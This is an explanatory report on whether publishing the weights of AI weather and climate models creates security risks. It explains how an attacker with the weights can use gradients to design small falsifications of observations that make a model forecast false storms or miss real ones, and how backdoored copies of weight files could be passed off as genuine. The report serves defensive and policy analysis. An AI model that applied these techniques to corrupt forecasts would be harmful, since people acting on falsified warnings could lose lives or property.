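# Security risks of publishing the weights of AI weather and climate models

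## How AI weather models work and what publishing one means

An AI weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather from a description of current conditions. Developers train it on decades of past weather. Once trained, it can produce a two-week global forecast in about a minute on one specialised chip, whereas a conventional forecasting model needs a supercomputer. Weather services in Europe and the United States have run such models daily since 2025, alongside their conventional ones.

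Many of the leading models are also public. Anyone can download their designs and trained weights, run their own forecasts, and calculate exactly how a small change in the input would alter the result. Since 2025, security researchers have used this access to find slight falsifications of weather data that make a model forecast a nonexistent storm or miss a real one. Whether developers should stop publishing models for this reason depends partly on how the models produce forecasts and what exactly developers release.

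### From measurements to a warning

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) uses around 60 million quality-controlled observations from satellites, planes, boats, sea buoys and ground stations to set the starting point of its forecasts. These observations still leave gaps, and a forecasting model needs a value for every variable at every point on a global grid.

Data assimilation fills the gaps. The centre takes a short forecast it made a few hours earlier, called the "background", and corrects it towards the new measurements. ECMWF uses four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The fourth dimension is time, since the method fits measurements spread over several hours. The corrected state is called the "analysis", and the next forecast starts from it.

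How far a measurement moves the analysis depends on how much error the centre expects in the measurement and in the background. For one temperature at one place the rule is:

analysis = background + K × (measurement − background), where K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

Here σ_b is the typical error of the background and σ_o that of the instrument. Suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C and is usually off by 1 degree, while a thermometer that is usually off by 2 degrees reads 13 °C. Then K is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the analysis is 10.6 °C. A real system solves for millions of values together. Errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated, so one reading also shifts the temperature, wind and pressure around it. The smaller the background error the centre assumes, the less weight any single reading gets, whether it is sound, faulty or forged.

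The analysis then goes into the model as a long list of numbers. GraphCast and GenCast, two models from Google DeepMind, use a grid of roughly a million points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart (about 28 km at the equator). *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, lists six variables that both models output at each of 13 heights: two components of horizontal wind, vertical wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential (in effect, the height of a pressure surface). One state of the atmosphere therefore takes some 81 million numbers, not counting the surface fields.

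GraphCast takes the two latest states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and computes the state six hours ahead. It then uses its output as the newest state and repeats the calculation, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. GenCast moves 12 hours at a time and needs half as many. Any error in the starting state passes through every step and can grow on the way.

The atmosphere amplifies small differences, so a single forecast gives little idea of how much to trust it. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble of many slightly different forecasts, called members, for the same period. The spread among them shows the uncertainty. If 45 of 50 members bring a cyclone ashore in the same place, forecasters can predict landfall there with some confidence. The members can differ in their starting states, in the randomness built into the model, or in the version of the model used. Conventional ensembles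 have about 50 members because each one takes a lot of computing. Google DeepMind raised its cyclone ensemble to 1,000 members for the 2026 hurricane season to catch rare cases, such as a storm that strengthens very fast.

People still issue the warnings. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in 2025, the US National Hurricane Center had Google DeepMind's cyclone model among its guidance. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model predicted the storm's rapid intensification and landfall, which helped the centre warn early. But in its terms, Google tells users never to rely on its WeatherNext models as their only source where life and property are at stake, and to defer to the official services.

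### Equations and past weather

The conventional method, numerical weather prediction, starts from the laws of physics. ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), for example, solves equations for the atmosphere forward in time on a grid with points 9 km apart. Instead of these equations, an ordinary AI weather model has a general-purpose structure with millions of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune until the output matches past weather.

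AI weather models need a complete record of past weather to train on, and raw measurements are too patchy. Most of the models use ERA5, a reanalysis from ECMWF. To make a reanalysis, scientists run one modern data assimilation system over decades of past measurements, which produces a consistent history of the atmosphere on a regular grid. This history is an estimate that contains errors from the measurements and from the physics model used to produce it, and an AI model trained on it picks up some of both.

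*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), which tests models over Africa, sets out how this went for GraphCast. The training data were ERA5 for 1979 to 2017. The quantity to minimise was a weighted average of squared errors, built from terms of the form

s · w · a · (x̂ − x)²

where x̂ is the forecast value, x the value in ERA5, a the weight for the grid point's latitude, and s and w the weights that balance variables and heights against one another. The training procedure adjusts all of GraphCast's roughly 37 million numbers, again and again, in whatever direction shrinks this average. The developers began with single steps and lengthened the chain to 12, or three days, so that the model also learned to work from its own output. For operational use they trained it further on the starting states of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

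Models trained to minimize squared error produce blurred long-range forecasts and underestimate extremes. If a storm could end up in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected error is the average of the two, which shows a weak storm spread across both. GenCast avoids this by using a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to generate one sharp possible outcome at a time. Users can generate many to see the range of outcomes.

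ECMWF reported that its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), uses about 1,000 times less energy than physics-based models and beats them on many measures by up to 20%. However, AIFS works on a much coarser grid than IFS, and early versions of some AI models forecast the paths of tropical cyclones well but their strength poorly.

AIFS and IFS start from the same analysis, so an error that survives data assimilation reaches both. Newer designs depend less on the analysis. WeatherNext 3, which Google launched in September 2026, also takes in the latest images from geostationary satellites and can start a new forecast every hour. The abstract of *WeatherNext 3* justifies this on the grounds that a model that starts only from an analysis inherits its biases. ECMWF's experimental system AI-DOP goes further and forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis.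 In such a system, a measurement reaches the forecast model without first passing through the correction against a background. In November 2026, ECMWF was bringing AI-DOP into real time.

An AI weather model starts from a recent analysis of the atmosphere, and anyone can check its forecast within days. An AI climate model runs for decades under assumed amounts of greenhouse gases, and its users want averages and extremes over many years rather than the weather on a given date. Some researchers train a network to imitate a whole physics-based climate model. Others replace one part of it, such as the treatment of clouds, and keep the physical equations for the rest. The exact starting state matters little to long-run statistics, so tampering with today's measurements has little effect on a climate projection. The record of past weather is also a less useful guide for climate models than for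 weather models, because it contains no example of a much warmer world. The field is moving quickly. Gavin (2026) wrote in *AI and climate modeling update*, on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that the state of things two years earlier "might as well be prehistory".

### What a developer hands over

"Publishing a model" can mean several things, and they give a user quite different powers.

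The architecture specifies the model's layers, how they connect, and the form of its inputs and outputs. GraphCast, for example, maps data from the grid onto a mesh of triangles covering the globe, passes information between neighbouring mesh points through 16 layers, and maps the result back to the grid. A research paper usually describes the architecture in enough detail for a specialist to rebuild it, but the rebuilt model can't produce useful forecasts until someone trains it.

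The weights are the numbers that training produced. They are the expensive part of the model, but they fit on a memory stick. The file for the current single-forecast version of AIFS takes up 994 megabytes. Neither the weights nor the architecture is useful without the other, but together they determine what the model will output for any input.

Inference code loads the weights, fetches a starting state and runs the forecast steps. *First AIFS model weights are now open* (Santa Cruz, Mertes and colleagues, 2024) describes a notebook that takes a newcomer through this process, including downloading current starting conditions from ECMWF's open data. A member of the public can thus run ECMWF's model from ECMWF's own description of today's atmosphere. Google DeepMind has released a compact model, WeatherNext 2-mini, that runs in a free online notebook. A user who has the weights, architecture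 and code can also differentiate the model, which means calculating how its output responds to each input. Security researchers call this level of access white-box, as opposed to grey-box (partial knowledge of the model) and black-box (its inputs and outputs only).

Training code lets a user change the weights. Google DeepMind published example code for training GraphCast and GenCast along with the weights, and pointed users to ERA5 for the data. Training a model from scratch takes serious hardware, but a university could get it. ECMWF used 16 high-end processors for about four days to train the current AIFS Single. Most users instead fine-tune, which means continuing the training of a finished model on new data, and takes less computing. ECMWF's published files leave out the optimiser state, a record that the training algorithm keeps as it runs. Fine-tuning without it is less convenient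 but still possible. Santa Cruz and colleagues named complete files as a goal.

The ERA5 dataset is open, but ECMWF fine-tuned the current AIFS partly on output from a prototype of its physics model that outsiders cannot get. Outsiders could train a similar model, but they would have to download the weights to have AIFS itself. Google DeepMind has recently moved towards opening its data too. Its *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) announced two multi-decade datasets in November, one for mapping precipitation worldwide and one of combined images from geostationary satellites.

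### Models and licences in late 2026

Most of the published weights carry one of two Creative Commons licences. CC BY 4.0 allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the source. CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares a modified version to share it on the same terms. The accompanying code usually comes under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence.

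A copy of GraphCast on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed as Google DeepMind's *DeepMind GraphCast*, still carries the non-commercial licence, but Google now offers the same family of models, renamed WeatherNext Graph and WeatherNext Gen, under the looser CC BY 4.0. ECMWF has used CC BY 4.0 from the start, and the model cards (the descriptions that accompany the files) for its *AIFS Single v2* and *AIFS ENS v2* list the same licence for the versions now in service. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) fine-tuned GraphCast while Google's older terms applied and released the resulting weights under the non-commercial licence.

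| Model | Type of forecast | Release of weights | Licence for weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (now WeatherNext Graph) | Single, 6-hour steps | 2023 | CC BY 4.0, formerly CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Google |
| GenCast (now WeatherNext Gen) | Ensemble, 12-hour steps | 2024 | CC BY 4.0 | Google |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | Ensemble, with cyclone tracks and strength | 6 August 2026 | CC BY 4.0 | Google DeepMind |
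| WeatherNext 2 and 2-mini | Ensemble | 6 August 2026 | CC BY 4.0 | Google DeepMind |
| AIFS Single | Single, 6-hour steps | 11 December 2024 (v0.2.1); v2 in 2026 | CC BY 4.0 | ECMWF |
| AIFS ENS v2 | Ensemble of 51, 6-hour steps | 2026 | CC BY 4.0 | ECMWF |
| GraphCastGFS v2 | Single, 6-hour steps | 2024 | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | NOAA |

Other developers have done the same. Nvidia has published trained weights for FourCastNet, Microsoft for Aurora, and IBM and NASA for Prithvi-WxC.

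The August 2026 release stands out because the models had already been in operational use. WeatherNext Cyclones is the version that ran during the 2025 hurricane season, and WeatherNext 2 is an update that Google DeepMind put into service in October 2025. The company's newest model, WeatherNext 3, may not be open. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced it as part of Search, Gemini, Maps and Google's cloud service. Google's list of open models doesn't include it, but the list still describes WeatherNext 2 as the latest and may be out of date. Customers who use WeatherNext models through the cloud service must agree not to reverse engineer them or extract their components. People who download the open weights already have those components and accept no such condition.

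### Who relies on them

ECMWF, Europe's main forecasting centre, began using AIFS operationally on 25 February 2025, after running it four times a day as an experiment since October 2023. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes an August 2025 version that fixed a fault in its precipitation forecasts. Version 2 followed on 12 May 2026, both as a single forecast and as the 51-member ensemble. The weights of both are public, and ECMWF's model cards describe them as the models it runs operationally.

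In the United States, NOAA began operating AIGFS, an AI counterpart to its physics-based Global Forecast System, in December 2025, together with an ensemble called AIGEFS. Both were developed from GraphCast. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that a 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart. AIGFS predicted cyclone tracks better than that counterpart at five to six days, but predicted cyclone strength somewhat worse. The AI ensemble has 31 members, which differ in both their starting states and their weights, because NOAA saved 31 versions of the model during training. NOAA combines them with 31 physics-based members, and the resulting 62-member ensemble outperformed either group alone across the major atmospheric fields.

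Both systems began as public demonstrations under the name Project EAGLE. NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* describes the project's history, and NOAA's *Ensemble Configuration* links to code and weights for both systems. NOAA's *Global EAGLE ensemble* gives a one-line command that downloads all 31 sets of ensemble weights without an account. These weights match the operational ensemble in number and origin, so they are probably the ones it went into service with. NOAA also lets people download a newer prototype, described in NOAA's *global-EAGLE*.

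On 27 July 2026 NOAA replaced the single-forecast system with version 1.1, which it had fine-tuned on four years of its own analyses with a new measure of error, partly to improve forecasts of cyclone strength. The National Weather Service's notice, *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), gives an address for the forecast data but not for the weights. Unless NOAA has posted the weights elsewhere, outsiders can obtain version 1.1's ancestor and earlier related models, but not version 1.1 itself.

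## Using a model to do harm versus attacking the model

People who call a published model "dangerous to release" may fear that its output will help someone do harm, or that its weights will help someone deceive the people who rely on it.

The first risk is misuse, in which the person running the model intends harm and the model's output helps them do it. A fraudster who uses a language model to write scam letters is misusing it, and a better model makes the fraud more effective.

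The second is an attack on the model, in which the attacker tries to make it fail for an honest user. Suppose a weather service uses AIFS to decide when to warn the public. An attacker could download the same weights, work out on their own computer which small change in the data would spoil the forecast, and then try to get that change into the data the service uses. The harm comes when people act on the false forecast. *Forecasting Fails* (2025), one of the studies that tested such changes, warns of serious consequences if weather services use these models without defences.

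A third, smaller risk is that someone alters published weights and passes the file off as the original, so the victim runs the attacker's model believing it is ECMWF's or Google's.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made a similar distinction in a 2024 report on open-weight models in general. NTIA's *Public Safety* separates harms that the person deploying a model intends from security flaws that the deployer doesn't want, and says the flaws are easier to prevent. A weather service under attack has a strong reason to install defences, whereas someone misusing a model will remove any they find.

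### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that predict how molecules and organisms behave or propose new designs. Their main risk is misuse. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but official reports raise the concern that the same abilities could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. NTIA pointed out that language models mostly pass on information that is already available, while design tools can create new information. Its report mainly covered very large models, but NTIA argued that sufficiently capable design tools should also be considered, whatever their size.

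Many of these tools are open. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they need individual follow-up. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 61.5% of the high-concern tools are fully open source, which would be eight of the 13. It also cites a survey of 375 biological tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

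These figures measure what the tools can do and who can get them, not the probability of an attack. Bengio and colleagues describe the step from capability to risk as the main gap in the evidence. NTIA noted that turning a computer design into a weapon still requires materials, laboratory equipment and the expertise to use them.

Some developers have nevertheless restricted access to their models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes two cases. Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through a hosted service, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. The company EvolutionaryScale offers its model ESM3 through a hosted service and has openly released only a smaller version. Google DeepMind also limits AlphaProteo, which designs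 proteins, to selected researchers.

Companies hold models back partly for fear of misuse and partly to sell access to them. Still, the company that vets people before they can use AlphaProteo lets anyone download its weather model, WeatherNext 2, and use it commercially.

Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, propose four risk levels for biological tools and would allow full open release only at the lowest. They argue that a skilled user with the code and weights can run, change and share the model unmonitored. The user can also remove built-in protections, and the developer can never recall the copies.

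### Forecasts as a means of harm

A forecast can help someone do harm too, so biology and weather models can't be neatly sorted into dangerous and harmless. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that built a detailed model of how epidemics would unfold in the United States. Other groups have published epidemic models, but this one contains fine-grained data on US geography and population, and the laboratory's government sponsor told it to restrict access. When a federal agency wants a forecast, it describes a scenario and the laboratory runs the model.

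The epidemic model is sensitive because its output depends on how an outbreak starts, which a malicious user might be able to influence. Nobody can choose where a hurricane forms, so a malicious user of a weather model can only plan around weather that is coming anyway.

Planning around the weather can be valuable in war. *Weather Research and Missile Defense*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Eisenhower's remark that the D-Day landings succeeded because the Allies had better meteorologists than the Germans. Weather still affects modern weapons. Turbulence can change the range of a high-energy laser by several orders of magnitude, and raindrops can damage a hypersonic missile. The US Air Force's 557th Weather Wing describes its mission as providing "a decisive warfighting edge", partly by exposing adversaries' vulnerabilities.

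CSIS also interprets China's 2023 crackdown on foreign weather stations on its territory as an admission that American weather research gives a decisive military advantage. That is a lot to infer from one policy. CSIS was arguing against budget cuts at NOAA and NASA, and the crackdown targeted instruments that collect measurements, which are a different asset from a forecasting model.

Military value alone doesn't make the weights dangerous, though, because the forecasts are already public. ECMWF and NOAA post global forecasts online, and an army can download them like anyone else. What matters is how much the weights add, and they do add a few things:

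- **Private data.** A force can start the model from its own estimate of the atmosphere, including measurements it keeps secret.
- **Adaptation.** A military weather service could fine-tune the model on its own records, as NOAA did with GraphCast.
- **Use on closed networks.** A force can run the model on its own machines. Greene (2024), in *USAF Weather Perspective*, listed computing on equipment in the field among the US Air Force's early successes with AI, and secure environments among its main difficulties.
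- **More forecasts.** A force can produce a far larger ensemble than the public ones for the place and day it cares about.

These gains are limited because a model on a closed network still needs an up-to-date description of the global atmosphere, and few armed forces can produce one without the civilian centres. The countries that can, such as the United States, also have the expertise to build their own models. Military Times' *Air Force using AI to improve weather models for military planning* quotes an official saying that the Air Force already used AI to extend its forecasts to parts of the world where it has no sensors on the ground. The weights probably help most when a country has useful measurements of its own but little experience building models. They offer little beyond the public forecast to a group with no private data.

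Misuse by armed forces is therefore a real risk of publishing weather models, but releasing the weights seems to increase it only modestly. Military reliance on forecasts also creates a reason to attack the models, since spoiling an enemy's forecasts can help win a battle. If a force relies on a published model, its opponents can study a copy of it.

### Tampered copies

Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" to mean interfering with an AI system's development in a way that changes how it behaves in use. One form is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. They write mainly about general-purpose AI and caution that nobody has established how feasible tampering is in practice. Some researchers expect ordinary security measures to be enough.

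An attacker could fine-tune a weather model's genuine published weights and upload the result under a familiar name. Users would soon notice crude tampering, because they can compare each forecast with the weather that follows. A backdoor would be harder to notice. For example, a model that gave wrong forecasts only when a cyclone approached one stretch of coast could pass months of routine checks. The cyclone would trigger the backdoor, so the attacker wouldn't have to falsify any measurements.

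This risk is smaller mainly because it affects only people who download the wrong file. ECMWF trains its own model and holds the original, so it is less exposed than the companies, researchers and small weather services that take a copy from whichever model-sharing site offers one.

An easy defence against tampering is for the developer to publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Users can then compute the hash of their own copy and compare. The check is only as trustworthy as the place where the user found the published hash. It also can't verify a version that a third party has openly fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes the hash too. Users of those versions have to trust whoever made them.

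*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight AI, recommends commercial scanning tools for open models in critical infrastructure but acknowledges that the tools can't stop every misuse. Scanning a file for malicious code is fairly straightforward, but finding a backdoor among tens of millions of ordinary-looking weights is much harder. A clean scan therefore gives a weather service little assurance that a model is safe.

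### Safeguards that don't carry over

Much of the work on making open models safer is about preventing misuse, and several of its standard methods do not protect a weather model from attack.

One safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, as developers do with chatbots. This is of limited use even in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that biological models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse, so most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model. A weather model can't refuse either, but refusal wouldn't help if it could. The attacker searches for a damaging change using their own copy of the model on their own computer. The harmful forecast is then produced by a legitimate request from the weather service, which the model ought to answer.

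Another is filtering the training data. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), some developers of biological models have removed sensitive data to limit what the models can do with viruses. The paper proposes a shared process for deciding which data are sensitive, with narrow restrictions that leave most biological data open. Once the weights are public, however, others can fine-tune the model on the kind of data that was removed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that someone fine-tuned Evo, a model of DNA, on virus data less than a month after its release. The centre concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final".

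Weather models have no comparable training data to filter out. An attacker exploits the way the model responds to small changes in its input, and the model learned that response from the whole record of ordinary weather. Deleting the worst storms from ERA5 would make the model worse at forecasting storms without preventing the attack.

Restricting access to the weights affects both risks differently. It denies people the capability that a biological design tool would give them. For a weather model, it only stops an attacker from calculating the model's weak points exactly, and the attacker may be able to approximate them by other means. Even an attacker who has the weights still has to get false data into the forecast.

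The risk of misuse also lasts longer than the risk of attack. A biological tool that can help design something harmful will still be able to in ten years, whatever its developer releases later. An attack on a weather model works only while somebody relies on that model or a similar one. After NOAA replaced its single-forecast system in July 2026, a perturbation computed for the old version was useful only to the extent that it also worked on the new one. A weather service can therefore reduce its risk after the weights are published by replacing the model, but the developer of a biological tool cannot.

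### What weather researchers write about safeguards

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist that authors attach to their papers. Under "Safeguards", authors state whether they have taken precautions in releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse". The checklist's examples are language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. Authors can answer "N/A" if their paper poses no such risks.

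Four weather and climate papers from 2026 gave that answer. They are examples, not a survey, and can't show how common it is.

*Tyche* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, May 2026), which presents a fast model for ensemble forecasts, says that weather models built on physical data "do not pose high risks for malicious misuse", and gives deceptive content as an example of such misuse. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) similarly says that its model "poses no significant misuse risk" because it imitates atmospheric physics. *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (2026) comes with a trained model that turns ERA5 data into rainfall maps. The paper reports no misuse risk "of the kind contemplated by this question", since the model generates neither language nor images and involves no scraped or sensitive data.

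Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also answered "N/A" in October for *UtoMe*, a method for training weather models with less computation. This is the weakest example because they released code but no trained weights, so an attacker would first have to use the code to train a model.

All four answers to the question on the form are defensible, because it asks about misuse and there are few ways to misuse a weather model. But an author can answer it correctly without considering whether someone might attack the model, and by May 2026 *Forecasting Fails* had been public for about five months.

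Another item on the checklist, "Broader impacts", comes closer to covering attacks on a model. Under its guidelines, authors should consider harm from a system that is "used as intended but gives incorrect results", as well as harm from misuse. The guidelines don't mention an outsider who causes the incorrect results on purpose. Zhang and colleagues answered "N/A" here too, saying they saw no direct paths to harm beyond those of weather modelling in general. Xu and colleagues cited the benefits of better forecasts for aviation, energy, agriculture and disaster response, which are also the fields where a falsified forecast could do the most damage.

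## What the weights give an attacker

A weather model takes in millions of numbers, and a small change to any one of them barely affects the forecast. To make the model forecast a false storm without making a conspicuous change, an attacker has to alter many inputs slightly, each in the right direction. An attacker who has the weights can calculate those directions, but finding them without the weights can be very slow.

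### Levels of access

*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by their level of access to the model (white-box, grey-box or black-box), which determines what they can calculate.

With white-box access, an attacker has the architecture and weights, so they can run the model in private as often as they like, calculate how each input affects the forecast, and test a falsification before using it. ECMWF's AIFS is open to this because its operational weights are public. With grey-box access, the attacker may know only the architecture or the training method. They can't do these calculations on the real model, but may be able to train a similar one and study that. NOAA's upgraded AIGFS seems to be in this group, since outsiders can get the weights of the model it was developed from but apparently not its own. With black-box access, the attacker can only change the inputs and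 observe the output.

An attacker can also have more access to some parts of a forecasting system than to others. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the whole weather model but can't see inside the program that detects cyclones in the model's output. The attacker trains an imitation of that program and uses it with the weather model's real weights.

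Deng and colleagues assume white-box access, as does *Forecasting Fails*. Deng and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic because the leading models are public, and that it shows the worst an attacker could do. They leave the black-box case to future work. Such studies show what an attacker can do with the weights, but they don't measure how much less the same attacker could do without them.

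### One backward pass

The attacker first has to express the goal as a single number, J. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) gives the example of a false windstorm in London, where J is the lowest forecast wind speed in a box around the city. The attacker tries to raise J to storm strength, because the forecast then shows a storm across the whole city.

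The gradient is a list of numbers measuring how much J changes when each input changes slightly. A positive entry means raising that input raises J, and a large entry means a small change in that input changes J a lot.

An attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one input slightly, rerunning the forecast, recording the difference, and repeating this for every other input. Imgrund and colleagues attacked a coarse version of GenCast in which one state of the atmosphere has more than 5 million values, so this method would take more than 5 million forecasts to estimate a single gradient.

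Backpropagation gets the same list in one sweep. A neural network calculates its forecast in a long chain of simple steps, and the sweep goes through them in reverse. Suppose that the last two steps are

b = 2a₁ − 5a₂, and then J = 3b

J rises by 3 for each unit of b, and b rises by 2 for each unit of a₁ and falls by 5 for each unit of a₂. So J changes by 3 × 2 = 6 per unit of a₁, and by 3 × (−5) = −15 per unit of a₂. If a₁ and a₂ came out of earlier steps, the sweep carries the 6 and the −15 further back in the same way. When a number feeds into several later ones, the sweep adds up the contributions:

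∂J/∂a = Σ (∂J/∂bₖ) × (∂bₖ/∂a)

Here a is a number going into a step and the bₖ are the numbers coming out of it. Each extra input adds a little arithmetic to the backward pass, whereas the one-at-a-time method would need another whole forecast. The backward pass usually takes only a few times as much computing as the forecast itself.

In this example, the weights are 2, −5 and 3. An attacker who knows only the architecture knows that b depends on a₁ and a₂, but not how strongly or in which direction, so they can't do the sweep.

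Developers need backpropagation to train a model, so the software already includes it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) points out that in the usual AI frameworks, a single function call returns the gradient of any output with respect to any input. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used one backward pass through GraphCast to find how its forecast error depended on both the whole starting state and adjustments to the model.

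Gradients are harder to compute for GenCast, which produces each 12-hour step by cleaning up random noise in about 40 stages. Calculating a gradient through all of them takes too much computing, so Imgrund and colleagues used the gradient of a two-stage version, which was close enough to work on the full model. An attacker may therefore need more than the weights for some models, though Imgrund and colleagues have also published their code.

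### A toy forecast

A simple example shows how much the gradient is worth. Suppose that a forecast is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and that each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01:

forecast = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

If every input changes at random by about 0.1, each change moves the forecast by about 0.001, up or down. Most of these movements cancel out, so the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, it is 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1.

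Now suppose an attacker makes changes of the same size but matches their signs to the weights, raising an input where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the forecast the same way, and the total is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10, which is 100 times the effect of the random changes. With a million inputs, the ratio would be 1,000.

The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so an attacker who has the weights can read off their signs. Without the weights, an attacker can find the signs by testing one input at a time, which takes about 10,000 trials, or nearly 14 years at two forecasts a day. After 1,000 trials, or 500 days, the attacker knows only a tenth of the signs. Even then, changing just those inputs in the directions given by their signs moves the forecast by 1, ten times the typical effect of changing all 10,000 inputs at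 random.

The toy leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- In a real model, some inputs matter far more than others, and neighbouring inputs tend to have similar effects. The advantage over random changes therefore won't be exactly the square root of the number of inputs.
- A real model isn't a simple sum, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes. Attackers take a small step, recalculate the gradient and step again. Imgrund and colleagues used 50 rounds.
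- The gradient depends on the weather. An input that matters when a storm is forming to the west may be irrelevant a week later. Anyone with the weights can recalculate the gradient from each new analysis, but what a trial-and-error attacker has learned goes out of date.
- The toy attacker can set every input directly. A real one has to get false measurements past quality control and data assimilation.

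Testing inputs one at a time is also a poor way to attack a black box. Better methods change many inputs at once and use the results to estimate which changes help the attack. According to Imgrund and colleagues, 1,000 trials, or "queries", is at the low end of what such attacks usually need. That many queries would take about 500 days if the model runs once every 12 hours, or 250 days if it runs four times a day.

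The 500-day figure probably understates how hard a direct black-box attack on a running weather service would be. The attacker would have to get false data into the service's model for each query, so 1,000 queries would require 1,000 successful falsifications, any of which might be noticed. The attacker would also see only the forecast made from the altered data, and would have to guess what the service would have predicted otherwise. In the toy example, one change moves the forecast by 0.001, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between one day's weather and the next.

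The delay disappears if the attacker can submit inputs freely. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), which studies attacks on forecasts of electricity demand, makes the general point that attackers can estimate a hidden model's gradient if they can query it. A company that kept its weather model secret but let customers run it from their own starting conditions would allow such queries. An attacker could also avoid querying the real model by working on a substitute.

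### Random noise and chosen changes

Developers often test a model by adding random noise to its inputs, and many models pass. This test doesn't show how the model responds to deliberately chosen changes.

FourCastNet's developers ran the model many times with random noise added to its starting state, and the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the undisturbed one. *Forecasting Fails* describes this test and then uses the gradient to find changes that shift the forecast substantially. One set of changes altered only the temperature near the ground, across the whole globe, and had 0.565 times the total size of the noise. Another altered the same temperature over a patch of South America and had 0.105 times the total size of the noise.

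This comparison makes the chosen changes look smaller than they are. The noise was spread over 20 variables across the globe, while the chosen changes affected only one variable and, in the second case, only a small part of the map. Based on the grid dimensions in the paper, the typical change at an altered point was about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the global case and about twice as large over South America. The test of the noise is also lenient, because averaging many forecasts hides the errors in each.

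Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, using FuXi, another AI weather model. For each of 12 cyclones in the western North Pacific, they used FuXi's gradients to search for the change to the starting state that would most alter the forecast around the cyclone five days later. These optimised changes grew faster than random changes scaled to the same overall size. They also grew faster than FuXi's own errors from earlier forecasts, which have a more realistic pattern than random noise.

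The size of the change still mattered. For Typhoon Chanthu in 2021, an optimised change about as large as the usual error in an analysis moved the forecast track by more than 1,400 km at five days. With the limit on the change set to a quarter of that size, in the energy units that Pu and colleagues used, the track moved by less than 400 km.

Random noise has little effect partly because some AI models remove it. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added noise as large as each variable's normal variation, far more than any plausible measurement error. Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. GraphCast and AIFS were severely disturbed, and FourCastNet, which becomes unstable within about two weeks even without added noise, diverged quickly.

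*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that AI forecasting models lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can predict the real atmosphere. But a model that damps tiny random disturbances can still amplify a broad, organised pattern, and an attacker with the gradient can search for one. Pu and colleagues removed details smaller than about 200 km from the gradient at each step, and the remaining large-scale patterns were still enough to shift a typhoon's forecast track.

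### Physics-based models have gradients too

This weakness may not be unique to AI models, although *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) comes close to saying it is. The white paper accepts that damaging changes also exist for physics-based models, but says the cost and time needed to find them make such attacks "unfeasible". Mahendran and colleagues wrote it at the technology company Eviden under a contract with ECMWF, which published it with a note that the views are the authors' own.

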